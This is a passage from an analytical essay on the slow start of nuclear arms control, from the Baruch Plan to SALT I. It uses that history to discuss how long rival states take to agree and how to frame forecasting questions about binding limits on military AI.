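# From the Baruch Plan to SALT: what the slow start of nuclear arms control implies for forecasts of military AI agreements

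## Nuclear arms control from 1946 to 1972

Nuclear arms control is the attempt by governments to limit the testing, number, deployment or use of nuclear weapons through agreements with their rivals. It began in June 1946, ten months after American atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, when the United States proposed putting all atomic energy under an international body. The proposal failed, and seventeen years passed before the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty restricting nuclear tests. The two superpowers did not accept any ceiling on their long-range missiles until 1972.

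Nuclear arms control is one of the few precedents for forecasting whether, and how soon, rival states will agree to limit military artificial intelligence (AI in weapons, targeting and command), and it is unusually well documented. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the first years of atomic diplomacy, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) describe nuclear technology as a particularly promising case for anyone thinking about the control of a new and powerful technology. They also warn that the episode is, to some extent, a single observation, and that one large shock could have changed its outcome.

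An arms control agreement is a commitment between rival states that limits the testing, number, deployment or use of a weapon. It is a binding limit if it has legal force and includes the leading rivals in the technology. A confidence-building measure, such as a hotline or advance notice of manoeuvres, reduces misunderstanding without limiting any weapon. Comprehensive control places a whole technology under international authority, while a partial measure deals with one part of the problem, such as tests in the atmosphere. Governments began in 1946 by seeking comprehensive control, but everything they had signed by 1972 was a partial measure or a confidence-building measure.

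### From the Acheson-Lilienthal report to the Baruch Plan

In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada declared that no single nation could keep a monopoly of atomic weapons and called for international control. *Disarmament Negotiations*, a 1956 White House chronology, records that the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers agreed in Moscow that December to sponsor a UN Atomic Energy Commission. The General Assembly created it on 24 January 1946 and asked it for proposals to confine atomic energy to peaceful uses, eliminate atomic weapons and protect complying states against violations by others.

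The United States now needed a policy to bring to the new commission. Secretary of State James Byrnes gave the job to a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson. Acheson turned for help to a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, the head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power company. The board's most influential scientist was the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, a leading figure in the wartime bomb project. In March 1946 the consultants finished *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), which soon became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

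The consultants unanimously rejected the obvious starting point, a ban on the bomb policed by inspectors. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* argues that peaceful and military work with atomic energy share most of their steps, using the same mines, refineries and reactors. An inspector at a national plant would therefore have to establish what the owners intended to do with the product, without their cooperation if they were cheating. By one estimate that the board cited, a single plant for separating uranium by diffusion would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check on people as well as on instruments and accounts. An agency that only did policing could not expect to attract good scientists or keep up with new techniques. And as long as nations ran dangerous plants of their own, they would suspect each other, which would give them a reason to start secret programmes.

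So the board proposed to take the dangerous activities out of national hands altogether. An international Atomic Development Authority would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium. It would run the mines and refineries, and build and operate the reactors and separation plants that make bomb material. Nations and private firms could keep the rest under licence: research reactors, the preparation of radioactive isotopes and, some years on, power stations. For fuel they would lease "denatured" material from the Authority, which the consultants thought unfit for bombs. (Zaidi and Dafoe point out that such denaturing is not technically possible.)

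*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed that the Authority own uranium mines and separation plants so that cheating would be visible. Any national mine or plant would be illegal whatever its purpose, so an inspector who found one would have found a violation without needing to prove a motive. The Authority would also spread its plants across countries in a strategic balance, so that no state would be far ahead of the others if the scheme collapsed. The United States would lose its lead by stages as the Authority took over. The board acknowledged this but argued that the American monopoly would disappear anyway and that control would only speed up the process.

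Bernard Baruch, a financier whom the government had made its representative on the UN commission, altered this design and presented the result in a speech on 14 June 1946. *The Baruch Plan* (1946) kept the Authority, which would own or manage every activity dangerous to world security and have a monopoly of research on atomic explosives. Baruch added a demand that the treaty fix penalties in advance for illegally possessing a bomb or bomb material, seizing the Authority's plants, obstructing its work, or running dangerous projects without its licence.

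Baruch's proposal to punish violators conflicted with the United Nations Charter, under which the Security Council could penalise a state only if all five great powers agreed. A great power that broke the agreement could therefore block its own punishment. Baruch asked for an exception covering atomic energy alone: "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements." He argued that there would be little warning of a violation. Once the proposed Atomic Development Authority had plants in many countries, he said, a government that seized one might have a bomb within twelve months, perhaps sooner. He left the nations to decide the penalties.

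Baruch put American disarmament last. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after governments had agreed on an adequate system of control, put it into effective operation and set punishments for breaking the rules. Until then it would release information in stages, giving enough each time for the next step. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto. Other countries would first have to open their uranium resources to a survey, a serious disclosure for the Soviet Union, while the United States gave up little early on and could withdraw partway through, losing little. They also find the plan friendlier to private business than the consultants' version, with mining and refining left to industry. Baruch was vaguer in his speech, where he promised to bring uranium and thorium under the Authority's "dominion" and said that the exact form of control would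 depend on local conditions.

### The Soviet counterproposal and the end of the UN talks

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, responded on 19 June 1946 with a draft treaty that reversed the order of steps in Baruch's plan. The text appears in *The USSR Proposes Disarmament* (Potyarkin and Kortunov, 1986), a Moscow collection of documents with strongly partisan commentary. The parties would promise never to use, make or store atomic weapons, and would destroy existing ones, all of which were American, within three months of the treaty's entry into force. Violation would be a grave crime against humanity, but each state would pass its own laws to punish offenders, within six months. The draft did not provide for inspectors or for international ownership of mines or reactors.

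The Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), whose foreign minister H. V. Evatt was in the chair, cabled home that evening about how the proposal sounded in the room. Gromyko had asked for two committees, one on exchanging scientific information and one on preventing harmful uses, the second of which would look at policing and sanctions later. He had spoken of the importance of unanimity without dealing explicitly with the veto. Canada, Britain, China, Brazil and Mexico all spoke in general support of Baruch, though the Canadian delegate suggested that the commission should not spend too much time on procedure at that stage. (The White House chronology puts Gromyko's proposal in July. The cable and the Soviet text agree on June.)

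The two sides never agreed on the order in which the plan's steps should happen. On 30 December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the essentials of the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The margin meant little because a control scheme without the Soviet Union would not have covered the country most likely to build the next bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe describe the abstentions as an effective veto.

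In June 1947 the Soviet Union partly accepted inspection. Its new proposals, which Potyarkin and Kortunov also print, called for an International Control Commission with its own staff. The inspectors would visit mines and plants periodically, check stocks and records, weigh and analyse materials, and carry out special inspections when they suspected a violation. But the plants would stay in national hands, and the commission could only recommend penalties to the Security Council, where the veto applied. The American consultants had examined and rejected a similar arrangement the year before. In September the UN commission reaffirmed the American plan by ten votes to one.

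By the spring of 1948, the UN Atomic Energy Commission had reached an impasse, according to its *Third Report of the Atomic Energy Commission to the Security Council* (1948), and on 17 May its members voted nine to two to adjourn indefinitely. That November the UN General Assembly recorded its "deep concern at the impasse" and asked the six governments that had sponsored the commission to look for a basis for agreement. The commission's working committee met again the following June and resolved, by eight votes to two, that further study would be of no use until the six had found such a basis, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note* on those meetings. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, and in October the six reported that their differences were fundamental.

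Comprehensive control of atomic energy had been a live negotiation for about two years. It survived much longer as a slogan.

### Disarmament talks and the testing moratorium, 1952 to 1962

The General Assembly set up a new Disarmament Commission in January 1952, and the arguments of the 1940s continued there largely unchanged. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Arms Control in the Cold War* dismisses most of the proposals of these years as empty, propagandistic schemes for abolishing the bomb as part of general disarmament. Meanwhile, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, the arsenals grew from a total of fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

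Hydrogen bombs, which draw much of their energy from fusion and can be hundreds of times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, led diplomats to a narrower subject, nuclear testing. The United States exploded its first hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union followed in August 1953. In March 1954 an American test at Bikini atoll in the Pacific reached about 15 megatons, almost double the predicted yield. Its fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and the people of a nearby atoll. The next month India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a standstill on testing. The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*, the fullest short account of the negotiations that followed, dates them from May 1955, when the Soviet Union included an end to testing in a broader disarmament plan.

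President Dwight Eisenhower tried a different approach in July 1955, at a meeting of heads of government in Geneva. He proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange military blueprints and let each other photograph their territory from the air. The plan, known as Open Skies, would have made it harder to prepare a surprise attack unseen, but it would not have removed or capped any weapons. The General Assembly endorsed it that December as a "confidence building" measure, alongside a Soviet plan for inspectors on the ground. The Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, turned Open Skies down again in February 1956. Eisenhower was still citing the offer that October, in his *Statement by the President Reviewing the Government's Policies and Actions*. There he refused to stop nuclear testing without safeguards and counted fourteen American disarmament proposals that the Soviet Union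 had rejected in two years.

The two sides disagreed over whether a test ban could stand alone, and each rejected a separate ban at some point. The Soviet Union proposed one late in 1955. For three years the Western powers insisted that a ban must come with other measures, above all an end to the production of bomb material. The United States and Britain dropped this condition only in January 1959. In June 1961 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, reversed his government's position and tied a test ban to general and complete disarmament, meaning the abolition of national armed forces and arsenals. That November he went back to a separate ban, this time with no controls. The move from comprehensive schemes to partial measures was therefore not steady. Potyarkin and Kortunov print a full Soviet draft treaty on general and complete disarmament dated March 1962, a little over a year before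 the test ban.

Some of the decade's useful work was technical. In July and August 1958, experts from four Western and four Eastern bloc countries met in Geneva to work out how to detect secret nuclear tests. They agreed on a system of 170 to 180 control posts on land and ten on ships, regular and special aircraft flights, and site visits when instruments could not distinguish an explosion from an earthquake. Their governments then disagreed for years about the site visits.

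Britain and the United States welcomed the experts' report and offered to suspend testing for a year once negotiations began. The three nuclear powers opened a conference in Geneva on 31 October 1958, and the Soviet Union finished a last series of tests on 3 November. For nearly three years after that, none of the three exploded a nuclear weapon. This moratorium rested on separate public statements with various caveats, so it restrained the leading rivals without binding them. Eisenhower announced in December 1959 that the United States no longer felt bound by it, though he promised notice before any test. France, which had accepted no restraint, tested its first bomb in February 1960. On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union said it would resume testing, and did so two days later. The United States followed within about two weeks.

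The Geneva conference continued until January 1962 and ended without a treaty. A new Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee took up the subject in March and soon reached an impasse too.

### Antarctica, the hotline and the Limited Test Ban Treaty

The first treaty of the period, the Antarctic Treaty, followed scientific cooperation. Twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, had worked together in Antarctica during the International Geophysical Year, a research programme of 1957 and 1958. They signed the treaty on 1 December 1959, and it entered into force on 23 June 1961. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, calls it the first arms control agreement after the Second World War. The treaty bans military bases, military manoeuvres and the testing of any weapon on the continent. Article V also prohibits nuclear explosions and the dumping of radioactive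 waste there.

The 1959 Antarctic Treaty restricted nuclear weapons only in Antarctica. Musto (2019), in *Antarctic Arms Control at 60*, writes that it preserved the continent's non-militarised status, so no country had to remove anything. The treaty nevertheless has legal force and includes both superpowers, so on a literal reading it is a binding limit on nuclear weapons that predates the test ban by four years.

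In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct communications link between Washington and Moscow. The hotline, originally a teleprinter circuit, let the two leaders exchange messages quickly in an emergency. It is a textbook example of a confidence-building measure and did not limit the weapons either government could build, test or deploy.

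After eight years of effort, the three powers agreed on a test ban the same summer. On 10 June President John F. Kennedy announced that they would meet in Moscow, and he promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere unless another country did so first. On 2 July Khrushchev called for a ban that left out underground tests, an idea he had rejected when Britain and the United States proposed it the year before. Talks began in Moscow on 15 July, the negotiators initialled a text on 25 July, and the foreign ministers signed it on 5 August. The U.S. Senate consented by 80 votes to 19 in September, and the treaty entered into force on 10 October 1963.

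The Limited Test Ban Treaty prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. These were the places where each side thought it could detect a violation with its own instruments, so the treaty needed no inspectors. Underground tests stayed legal if they spread no radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. France and China did not sign.

The treaty's text shows how far ambitions had shrunk. Its preamble names general and complete disarmament as the parties' "principal aim" and promises further talks on ending all tests, but its binding articles cover only three environments. Testing continued underground. The Foreign Policy Research Institute calculates that 54 per cent of all American tests between 1945 and 1980 took place after 1963, and it finds that the treaty did nothing to slow the growth of the arsenals. The treaty did largely end atmospheric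 testing by the first three signatories, which had produced the fallout that started the campaign.

### From the Outer Space Treaty to SALT I

Agreements came faster after 1963, each covering a separate part of the problem. In 1958 the Soviet Union had proposed a package that would ban military uses of outer space and remove foreign military bases, which in practice meant American ones. The Outer Space Treaty of 27 January 1967 does not cover foreign bases. It bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit and from the Moon and other celestial bodies, which it reserves for peaceful purposes. Long-range missiles, which pass through space, remained legal, as did spy satellites and conventional weapons in orbit.

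The Non-Proliferation Treaty took longer. The United Nations yearbook for 1967 reports that the Eighteen-Nation Committee gave it high priority that year but adjourned on 14 December without finishing a draft. Governments signed the treaty on 1 July 1968, and it entered into force in 1970. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, while the five states that had already tested one could keep theirs and build more. Article VI obliges those five only to pursue negotiations towards ending the arms race and towards disarmament, and sets no deadline or numerical limits. France and China again did not join. Another treaty, signed in February 1971, banned nuclear weapons from the seabed.

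None of these agreements capped the superpowers' existing arsenals. Miller and Arbatov, in *The Rise and Decline of Global Nuclear Order?*, describe 1945 to 1970 as a period of unmanaged competition in which arms control agreements did not constrain states. That description seems fair for the size and make-up of the arsenals, but it is too strong for testing and for placing weapons in orbit.

President Lyndon Johnson had hoped to open talks on those arsenals in 1968, but the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia that August ended that plan. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in 1969 under Richard Nixon. Strategic weapons are the long-range weapons that each country could use to strike the other's homeland. The first round, SALT I, ended on 26 May 1972 with two agreements.

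The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited interceptors that might shoot down incoming missiles. It allowed each side two sites with a total of 200 interceptors, which the two governments later cut to 100. These limits ruled out a nationwide defence, but the treaty did not limit offensive missiles.

The other, the Interim Agreement, covered offensive missiles, mostly by freezing them at existing levels. The parties promised not to build new silos for intercontinental missiles and accepted caps on missile submarines and their launch tubes. The Arms Control Association's *Fifty Years Ago, the First Strategic Arms Limitation Agreements Were Concluded* (2022) gives the limits as follows.

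| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Silos for intercontinental missiles | 1,054 | 1,607 |
| Launch tubes on submarines | 656 | 740 |

The agreement did not cover bombers or limit the number of warheads, which left both sides free to put several on each missile. The Foreign Policy Research Institute, reviewing Cold War arms control up to 1979, concludes that "neither side gave up a single weapon system that it really wanted." The Arms Control Association judges the 1972 agreements more favorably, calling them a modest first step. The Authority Baruch proposed in 1946 would have owned the reactors and eventually emptied the arsenals, whereas the 1972 negotiators counted missile silos and submarine launch tubes and left ownership unchanged.

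### The forecaster's terms

Anyone who wants to turn this history into a forecast needs a few terms from statistics.

*Lag* is the time between a starting event and an agreement, so it depends on which event and which agreement are chosen. The lag from Baruch's speech to the signing of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, for instance, is a little over seventeen years.

A *reference class* is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the one being forecast. It might contain only nuclear treaties, or every attempt to limit a new weapon.

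The *base rate* is how often, or how fast, the event happened in the reference class. If four out of ten attempts produced an agreement within twenty years, the twenty-year base rate is 40 per cent.

The *hazard rate* is the chance per year that states reach an agreement, given that they have not reached one yet. Even a constant hazard rate of 5 per cent gives about a 40 per cent chance of an agreement within ten years, because the chance of ten years without one is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent.

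An *unfinished case* is an attempt that has not succeeded so far, so its full lag is unknown. Statisticians call such cases censored. In 1972, a ban on all nuclear tests, including underground ones, was an unfinished case. Talks had begun in 1955, so a forecaster could say only that the lag would be longer than seventeen years. Leaving such cases out of the reference class makes agreement look quicker and more likely than it was.

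## How long the lag was: choosing the event, the start and the end

The length of the lag depends on which event a forecaster counts from and which agreement they count to. Writers who look to nuclear history for guidance on a newer technology often say that cooperation took about two decades, which fits some of the dates but is far off for others.

### Nye's two decades and Schmidt's 18 years

Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist and former US assistant secretary of defense, used the two-decade figure several times in writing about cyber conflict. In *Controlling Cyber Conflict* (2017), he wrote that states took "about two decades to reach the first cooperative agreements". He gave no starting date, but he was describing the nuclear era, which began in 1945, and the first agreement he listed was the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, so he was rounding up from 18 years.

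Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, gave the unrounded number at a conference in Washington in late 2023, while arguing that AI would not allow so much time. Al-Sibai's *Former Google CEO Warns AI Could Endanger Humanity Within Five Years* reports his remark that a test-ban treaty came 18 years after the atomic bombings of Japan. The Hill's *AI could endanger humanity in 5 years* (2023) has the same figure. Schmidt's count is almost exact, because the treaty was signed one day before the eighteenth anniversary of Hiroshima, according to JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. So Nye in 2017 and Schmidt in 2023 used the same start and end.

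It is harder to tell which agreement marks the end of the lag in Nye's earlier versions. Nye (2011), in *Nuclear Lessons for Cyber Security?*, argued that American and Soviet leaders separately came to similar views about nuclear danger, and that "it was more than two decades before they led to formal cooperation". The same article calls the test ban the first formal agreement, but the test ban took 18 years, so "more than two decades" fits the Non-Proliferation Treaty better. Nye dates agreements on the size and make-up of the arsenals later, to the third decade of the nuclear era, which fits SALT.

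In *Is Cybersecurity Like Arms Control?* (The Huffington Post, 2015), Nye wrote that international norms had taken two decades, but the lag depends heavily on which norm is counted. His 2011 article describes a taboo against nuclear war that had lasted nearly seven decades, almost since the beginning of the nuclear age, though the US and Soviet governments didn't put it into a joint statement until 1985. The lag is close to zero if a forecaster counts the taboo itself and forty years if they count the statement.

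Nye also changed the date from which he measured the lag in cyber cooperation. In 2011 he counted from the World Wide Web, which dates from 1989, and asked whether governments might be approaching the point at which the nuclear rivals began to cooperate. In 2015 he thought that cyber vulnerability was nearing the two-decade point. In 2017 he counted from the late 1990s, when economies and armed forces had come to depend on the Internet, rather than from the 1970s, when it began. That put cyber cooperation at "about the two-decade mark". He had a sensible reason for choosing the later date, since there was little to protect in the 1970s, but counting from 1989 would have given 28 years.

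Nye likened the spread of the Web to the arrival of the hydrogen bomb, because both greatly increased the damage an attacker could do. On that analogy, the nuclear lag should be measured from the first hydrogen device in November 1952, which shortens the lag to the test ban to 10.8 years.

### Which agreement came first

The end of the lag also depends on which agreement is counted as the first. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung chooses the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, and Nye chooses the test ban of 1963. *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Treaty (SALT I)*, a page by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, calls SALT I the first agreement between the superpowers to limit their nuclear weapons systems. SALT I came twelve and a half years after the Antarctic Treaty, but each choice is defensible on its own definition.

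The Antarctic Treaty did not require either superpower to give up a weapon or a plan. The test ban changed their behaviour without limiting their arsenals, and Nye remarks that one could consider it largely an environmental treaty. He classes the Non-Proliferation Treaty as cooperation aimed at third parties, because its main restrictions fell on countries without the bomb. Only SALT I capped weapons that the two rivals had already built and were relying on. A forecast of any binding limit on military AI would therefore start with the test ban, but SALT I is the closer match for forecasting when rivals will cap the AI systems central to their war plans.

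The length of the lag also depends on whether it ends at signature or entry into force. Diplomats negotiated the Antarctic Treaty at a conference that lasted less than seven weeks, according to *450. Editorial Note* from the State Department's Office of the Historian, but the treaty took effect only in June 1961, after every signatory had ratified it. The gap between signature and entry into force was about two months for the test ban, four for SALT I and twenty for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Choosing one date over the other changes each of these lags by less than two years.

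### The lags side by side

The choice of start matters much more. The table below gives the lag to signature, in years. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957.

| Start | Antarctic Treaty (December 1959) | Limited Test Ban Treaty (August 1963) | Non-Proliferation Treaty (July 1968) | SALT I (May 1972) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima (August 1945) | 14.3 | 18.0 | 22.9 | 26.8 |
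| Baruch's speech (June 1946) | 13.5 | 17.1 | 22.0 | 25.9 |
| First Soviet test (August 1949) | 10.3 | 13.9 | 18.8 | 22.7 |
| Sputnik (October 1957) | 2.2 | 5.8 | 10.7 | 14.6 |
| Opening of SALT (November 1969) | – | – | – | 2.5 |

The bombing of Hiroshima is the natural starting point for measuring how long governments take to respond to a new weapon once they have seen what it does, but no single day marks that point for AI.

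Baruch's speech made the first detailed proposal, so counting from it measures how long diplomacy took. Foreign ministers had discussed atomic energy in Moscow six months before the speech, though the Soviet side put it last on a long agenda, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. Starting from the three-power declaration of November 1945 would add only seven months to the lag.

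One reason to start the lag at the first Soviet test, in August 1949, is that until then only one side had a weapon to trade. Baruch was asking the Soviet Union to give up a bomb it had not yet built, in return for a promise about bombs the United States already had. Military AI today is more like nuclear weapons after 1949 than before, since the United States and China both have advanced programmes. The objection is that the Soviet Union was already working on its bomb in 1946, so the bargaining was about two programmes even then.

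Sputnik is a good starting point for measuring the lag to SALT I, but for little else. The rocket that carried it was a long-range missile, the kind of weapon that the 1972 agreement froze, so the 14.6 years from Sputnik to the agreement is roughly how long the superpowers took to cap intercontinental missiles after one had visibly worked. Sputnik is a poor starting point for the test ban, because talks on testing had begun more than two years earlier. The 2.2 years from Sputnik to the Antarctic Treaty has no use in a forecast, because the Antarctic conference was not trying to limit missiles.

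Counting from the opening of talks gives the shortest lags, but the opening can be dated in more than one way. The test ban took 8.2 years from the first negotiations in May 1955, but less than two weeks from the start of the final round in Moscow. The start of SALT is also ambiguous. According to NTI, the United States proposed a freeze on strategic weapons in January 1964, and the Soviet Union, which had fewer of them, did not accept. President Johnson announced in July 1968 that the two governments had agreed to negotiate, and the talks began in November 1969. The lag to SALT I is more than eight years from the American proposal, just under four from the announcement and two and a half from the first session.

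Lags measured from the start of serious negotiations are short partly because governments seldom negotiate seriously until a deal looks possible. A forecaster can use the 2.5-year figure only after such talks have started. Before then, most of the uncertainty is about whether they will start at all.

### Carrying the lags over to AI

The simplest projection adds a nuclear lag to a starting date for AI. One candidate is 15 November 2013, when the parties to the CCW, the Geneva forum on conventional weapons, adopted a mandate to discuss autonomous weapons (Reaching Critical Will, *CCW adopts mandate to discuss killer robots*, 2013). Another is early 2023, when governments met in The Hague for their first international summit on military AI, a few months after the release of ChatGPT.

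| Nuclear lag | Years | From November 2013 | From early 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening of SALT to SALT I | 2.5 | 2016 | 2025 |
| First test-ban talks to test ban | 8.2 | 2022 | 2031 |
| First Soviet test to test ban | 13.9 | 2027 | 2037 |
| Baruch's speech to test ban | 17.1 | 2031 | 2040 |
| Baruch's speech to SALT I | 25.9 | 2039 | 2049 |

The 2013 start has the advantages of an exact date and the right participants. The United States, Russia and China were among the 117 states that agreed to the mandate, whose text Just Security printed at the time. But the parties only asked their chairperson to convene a four-day informal meeting of experts the following May "to discuss the questions" that lethal autonomous weapons raised. Baruch had opened with a complete scheme of control, whereas nobody in Geneva proposed one. The mandate also covered only those weapons, which leaves out AI in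 intelligence, planning and command.

The 2023 start covers the wider subject and is closer to when the technology began to look decisive. It has the same weakness as Nye's cyber clock, which is that if each surge in the technology restarts the count, agreement is always the same number of years away. A forecaster who prefers 2023 should say in advance what would justify another restart.

Three of the ten dates in the table have already passed without a binding limit. On 21 November 2026 the CCW's members pledged only to develop new rules within two years and left open whether those rules would be legally binding, according to *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report in The News International. The decisions of 2013 and 2023 therefore probably did not open negotiations of the kind that began in 1955 or 1969. The longer lags, measured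 from Baruch's speech, have not been ruled out, though partly because their dates have yet to arrive.

### How little one case can settle

It is more reasonable to treat the 17.1-year nuclear lag as one draw from a range of possible waits for a treaty, since the Cuban missile crisis might have happened in 1955 or not at all. All these projections instead treat the lag as a fixed delay that applies to any dangerous technology. How much can we learn about the underlying chance of a treaty from a single draw?

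If the hazard rate λ is constant, the probability of still having no agreement after t years is e^(−λt). This is the continuous form of multiplying by 0.95 each year. At high rates, λ is slightly larger than the chance of an agreement within a year, so a rate of 22 per cent means a chance of about 20 per cent. A common statistical standard rejects a value of λ if it gives a probability below 2.5 per cent either to a wait at least as long as the observed one or to a wait no longer than it.

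The highest rate not ruled out is the one at which only 2.5 per cent of waits would last 17.1 years or more. Solving e^(−17.1λ) = 0.025 gives λ = 0.216, or about 22 per cent a year. The lowest rate not ruled out is the one at which only 2.5 per cent of waits would end within 17.1 years. Solving 1 − e^(−17.1λ) = 0.025 gives λ = 0.0015, or about 0.15 per cent a year.

The chance of an agreement within ten years is 1 − e^(−10λ), which is 1.5 per cent at the low rate and 88 per cent at the high rate. The best-fitting rate is 1 divided by 17.1, or 5.8 per cent a year, which gives 44 per cent. A looser standard, which rejects any rate that would produce a lag this short or this long less than 10 per cent of the time, narrows the range only to between 6 and 74 per cent. The test ban alone therefore rules out little beyond near-certainty that an agreement will or won't come within ten years.

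The four treaties in the table of lags are not independent cases, because the same two governments signed them all during the same rivalry and the later treaties built on the earlier ones. Nye likewise writes that early steps in nuclear cooperation encouraged later ones. To narrow the range, a forecaster needs cases involving other weapons and other rivals.

A constant hazard rate also counts against 2031 as the expected date, because past years of talks would not shorten the expected wait. At a rate of 5.8 per cent a year, the average further wait in December 2026 is still 17.1 years, which runs to early 2044, and the chance of an agreement by the start of 2031 is about 21 per cent. Expecting an agreement in 2031 assumes that the hazard rate rises as talks go on, perhaps because governments learn or because small agreements build trust. That may be true, and Nye's history of nuclear learning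 gives it some support, but a single lag cannot establish it.

### Writing a question that can be settled

Much of the disagreement over the length of the lag comes from loose wording, which can also ruin a forecast. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether restaurants would regularly sell a dish of cultured meat for under $100. By the end of 2021 it was unclear what "regularly" or even "restaurant" meant, and an arbiter had to settle the dispute. Metaculus's *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommends a test from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which asks whether a clairvoyant looking at the future could say definitely that the event had or had not happened. "Will the great powers bring military AI under control?" fails this test. A usable question has to specify the parties, the legal force, the subject and the date.

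The first thing to specify is the parties, because a treaty can be real and still leave out the states that matter. The News International reports that about 100 countries want binding rules on autonomous weapons, but that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them at the November talks. The CCW needs the consent of all 128 members, and some observers want a new process outside it. Such a process could produce a treaty within a few years without any of the leading military powers. Requiring too many parties is also a mistake. A 1960 question about a test ban among all the nuclear powers would have resolved as "no" in 1963 because France stayed out.

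Forecast questions also need to distinguish signing a treaty from being bound by it. President Bill Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, but the Senate then rejected it. A Metaculus question from 2021 asks whether Washington will have signed a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons by the start of 2031. It could resolve as "yes" even if the treaty never bound the United States, and its title names no other country. Requiring the Senate's consent to ratification would be too strict, because it would exclude the half of SALT I that capped offensive missiles. That half was an executive agreement, as the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* notes, and did not need such consent. It is safer to ask whether an agreement is in force and legally binding on each named state, however that state approved it.

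A forecasting question about military AI agreements should specify the kind of system and what the agreement must restrict. The Antarctic Treaty shows why, since hardly anyone asking about nuclear arms control in 1946 had Antarctica in mind. The question should also specify how to treat foreseeable borderline cases, such as a text that only repeats existing law.

The date has to be specified to the day. A question asking whether the superpowers would sign a test ban within 18 years of Hiroshima would have resolved as "yes" with a day to spare. It would have resolved as "no" if it had required the treaty to be in force, because that happened about two months after the deadline.

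A question that meets these requirements might read: "Before 1 January 2037, will an agreement be in force that legally binds the United States, China and Russia and limits the testing, number, deployment or use of weapons that select and attack targets without further human action?" The fine print would include executive agreements and exclude political declarations, restatements of existing law, and limits confined to places where none of the three has such weapons. A deal between only two of the three would need a separate question. The title should be no broader than these terms, so "Will the world ban killer robots?" would be too broad. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* has the same rule.

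The wording also determines which nuclear lag is relevant. If we apply the same terms to nuclear weapons, with the United States and the Soviet Union as the named parties, the Antarctic Treaty does not qualify and the lag ends on the day the test ban entered into force, 17.3 years after Baruch's speech.

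## Why agreement took so long

The slow start of nuclear arms control can help forecast military AI agreements only if the same cause is present. Historians and political scientists disagree about that cause. Some think governments were slow to understand the weapons, or that the superpowers could not bargain until their arsenals were roughly equal. Others blame the dispute over inspectors, the unsettled future of Germany, or the politics and convictions of particular leaders.

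One way to compare these explanations is to ask whether each would have led a forecaster to expect a test ban in 1963 and limits on arsenals only in 1972. This test is lenient, since the people who proposed the explanations already knew the dates. It is stricter if an explanation must also account for why the testing moratorium of 1958 to 1961 never became a treaty and why the American proposal of 1964 to freeze strategic weapons failed.

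### Slow and uneven learning

In *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes*, Nye (1987) argues that governments learn when new knowledge gradually changes what they take their national interest to be. He found different degrees of learning in five nuclear subjects: the weapons' destructive power, the problem of controlling them, their spread to other countries, the stability of the arms race, and the make-up of the deterrent forces.

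At first the two sides learned separately. Khrushchev recalled that when he became party leader and learned the facts about nuclear power, he could not sleep for several days, and then became convinced that "we could never possibly use these weapons". Winston Churchill came to a similar view of the hydrogen bomb in 1955. But strategists had almost no experience to learn from. Alain Enthoven, a young civilian analyst at the Pentagon, once told a general while arguing over war plans that he had fought as many nuclear wars as the general had. Parts of the same government also learned at different speeds. In 1960 the US Strategic Air Command produced a plan for a 2,164-megaton strike on China as well as the Soviet Union.

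Nye describes learning as "lumpy and discontinuous", because large organisations often learn from crises. They can also learn from repetition. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, yet both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Players who expect to meet many more times may discover that they do better by cooperating. Informal meetings of scientists, such as the Pugwash conferences, reinforced what the governments were learning.

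The learning explanation gets the order of the agreements right. Nye argues that the superpowers began with subjects on which both gained, such as the spread of weapons to other countries, and reached their own arsenals last. But it does not explain why agreement came in 1963 rather than 1958, when the testing moratorium began. Governments also learned partly by negotiating. Early in SALT, Soviet officers complained that the Americans discussed sensitive military information in front of the civilians on the Soviet delegation, but these discussions got the Soviet officers and civilians talking to each other. A forecaster who expects serious talks only after governments have learned may therefore have the order backwards.

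### From American superiority to rough parity

Bargaining over arsenals is hard when one side is well ahead, because the leader is reluctant to give up its advantage and the other side to accept permanent inferiority.

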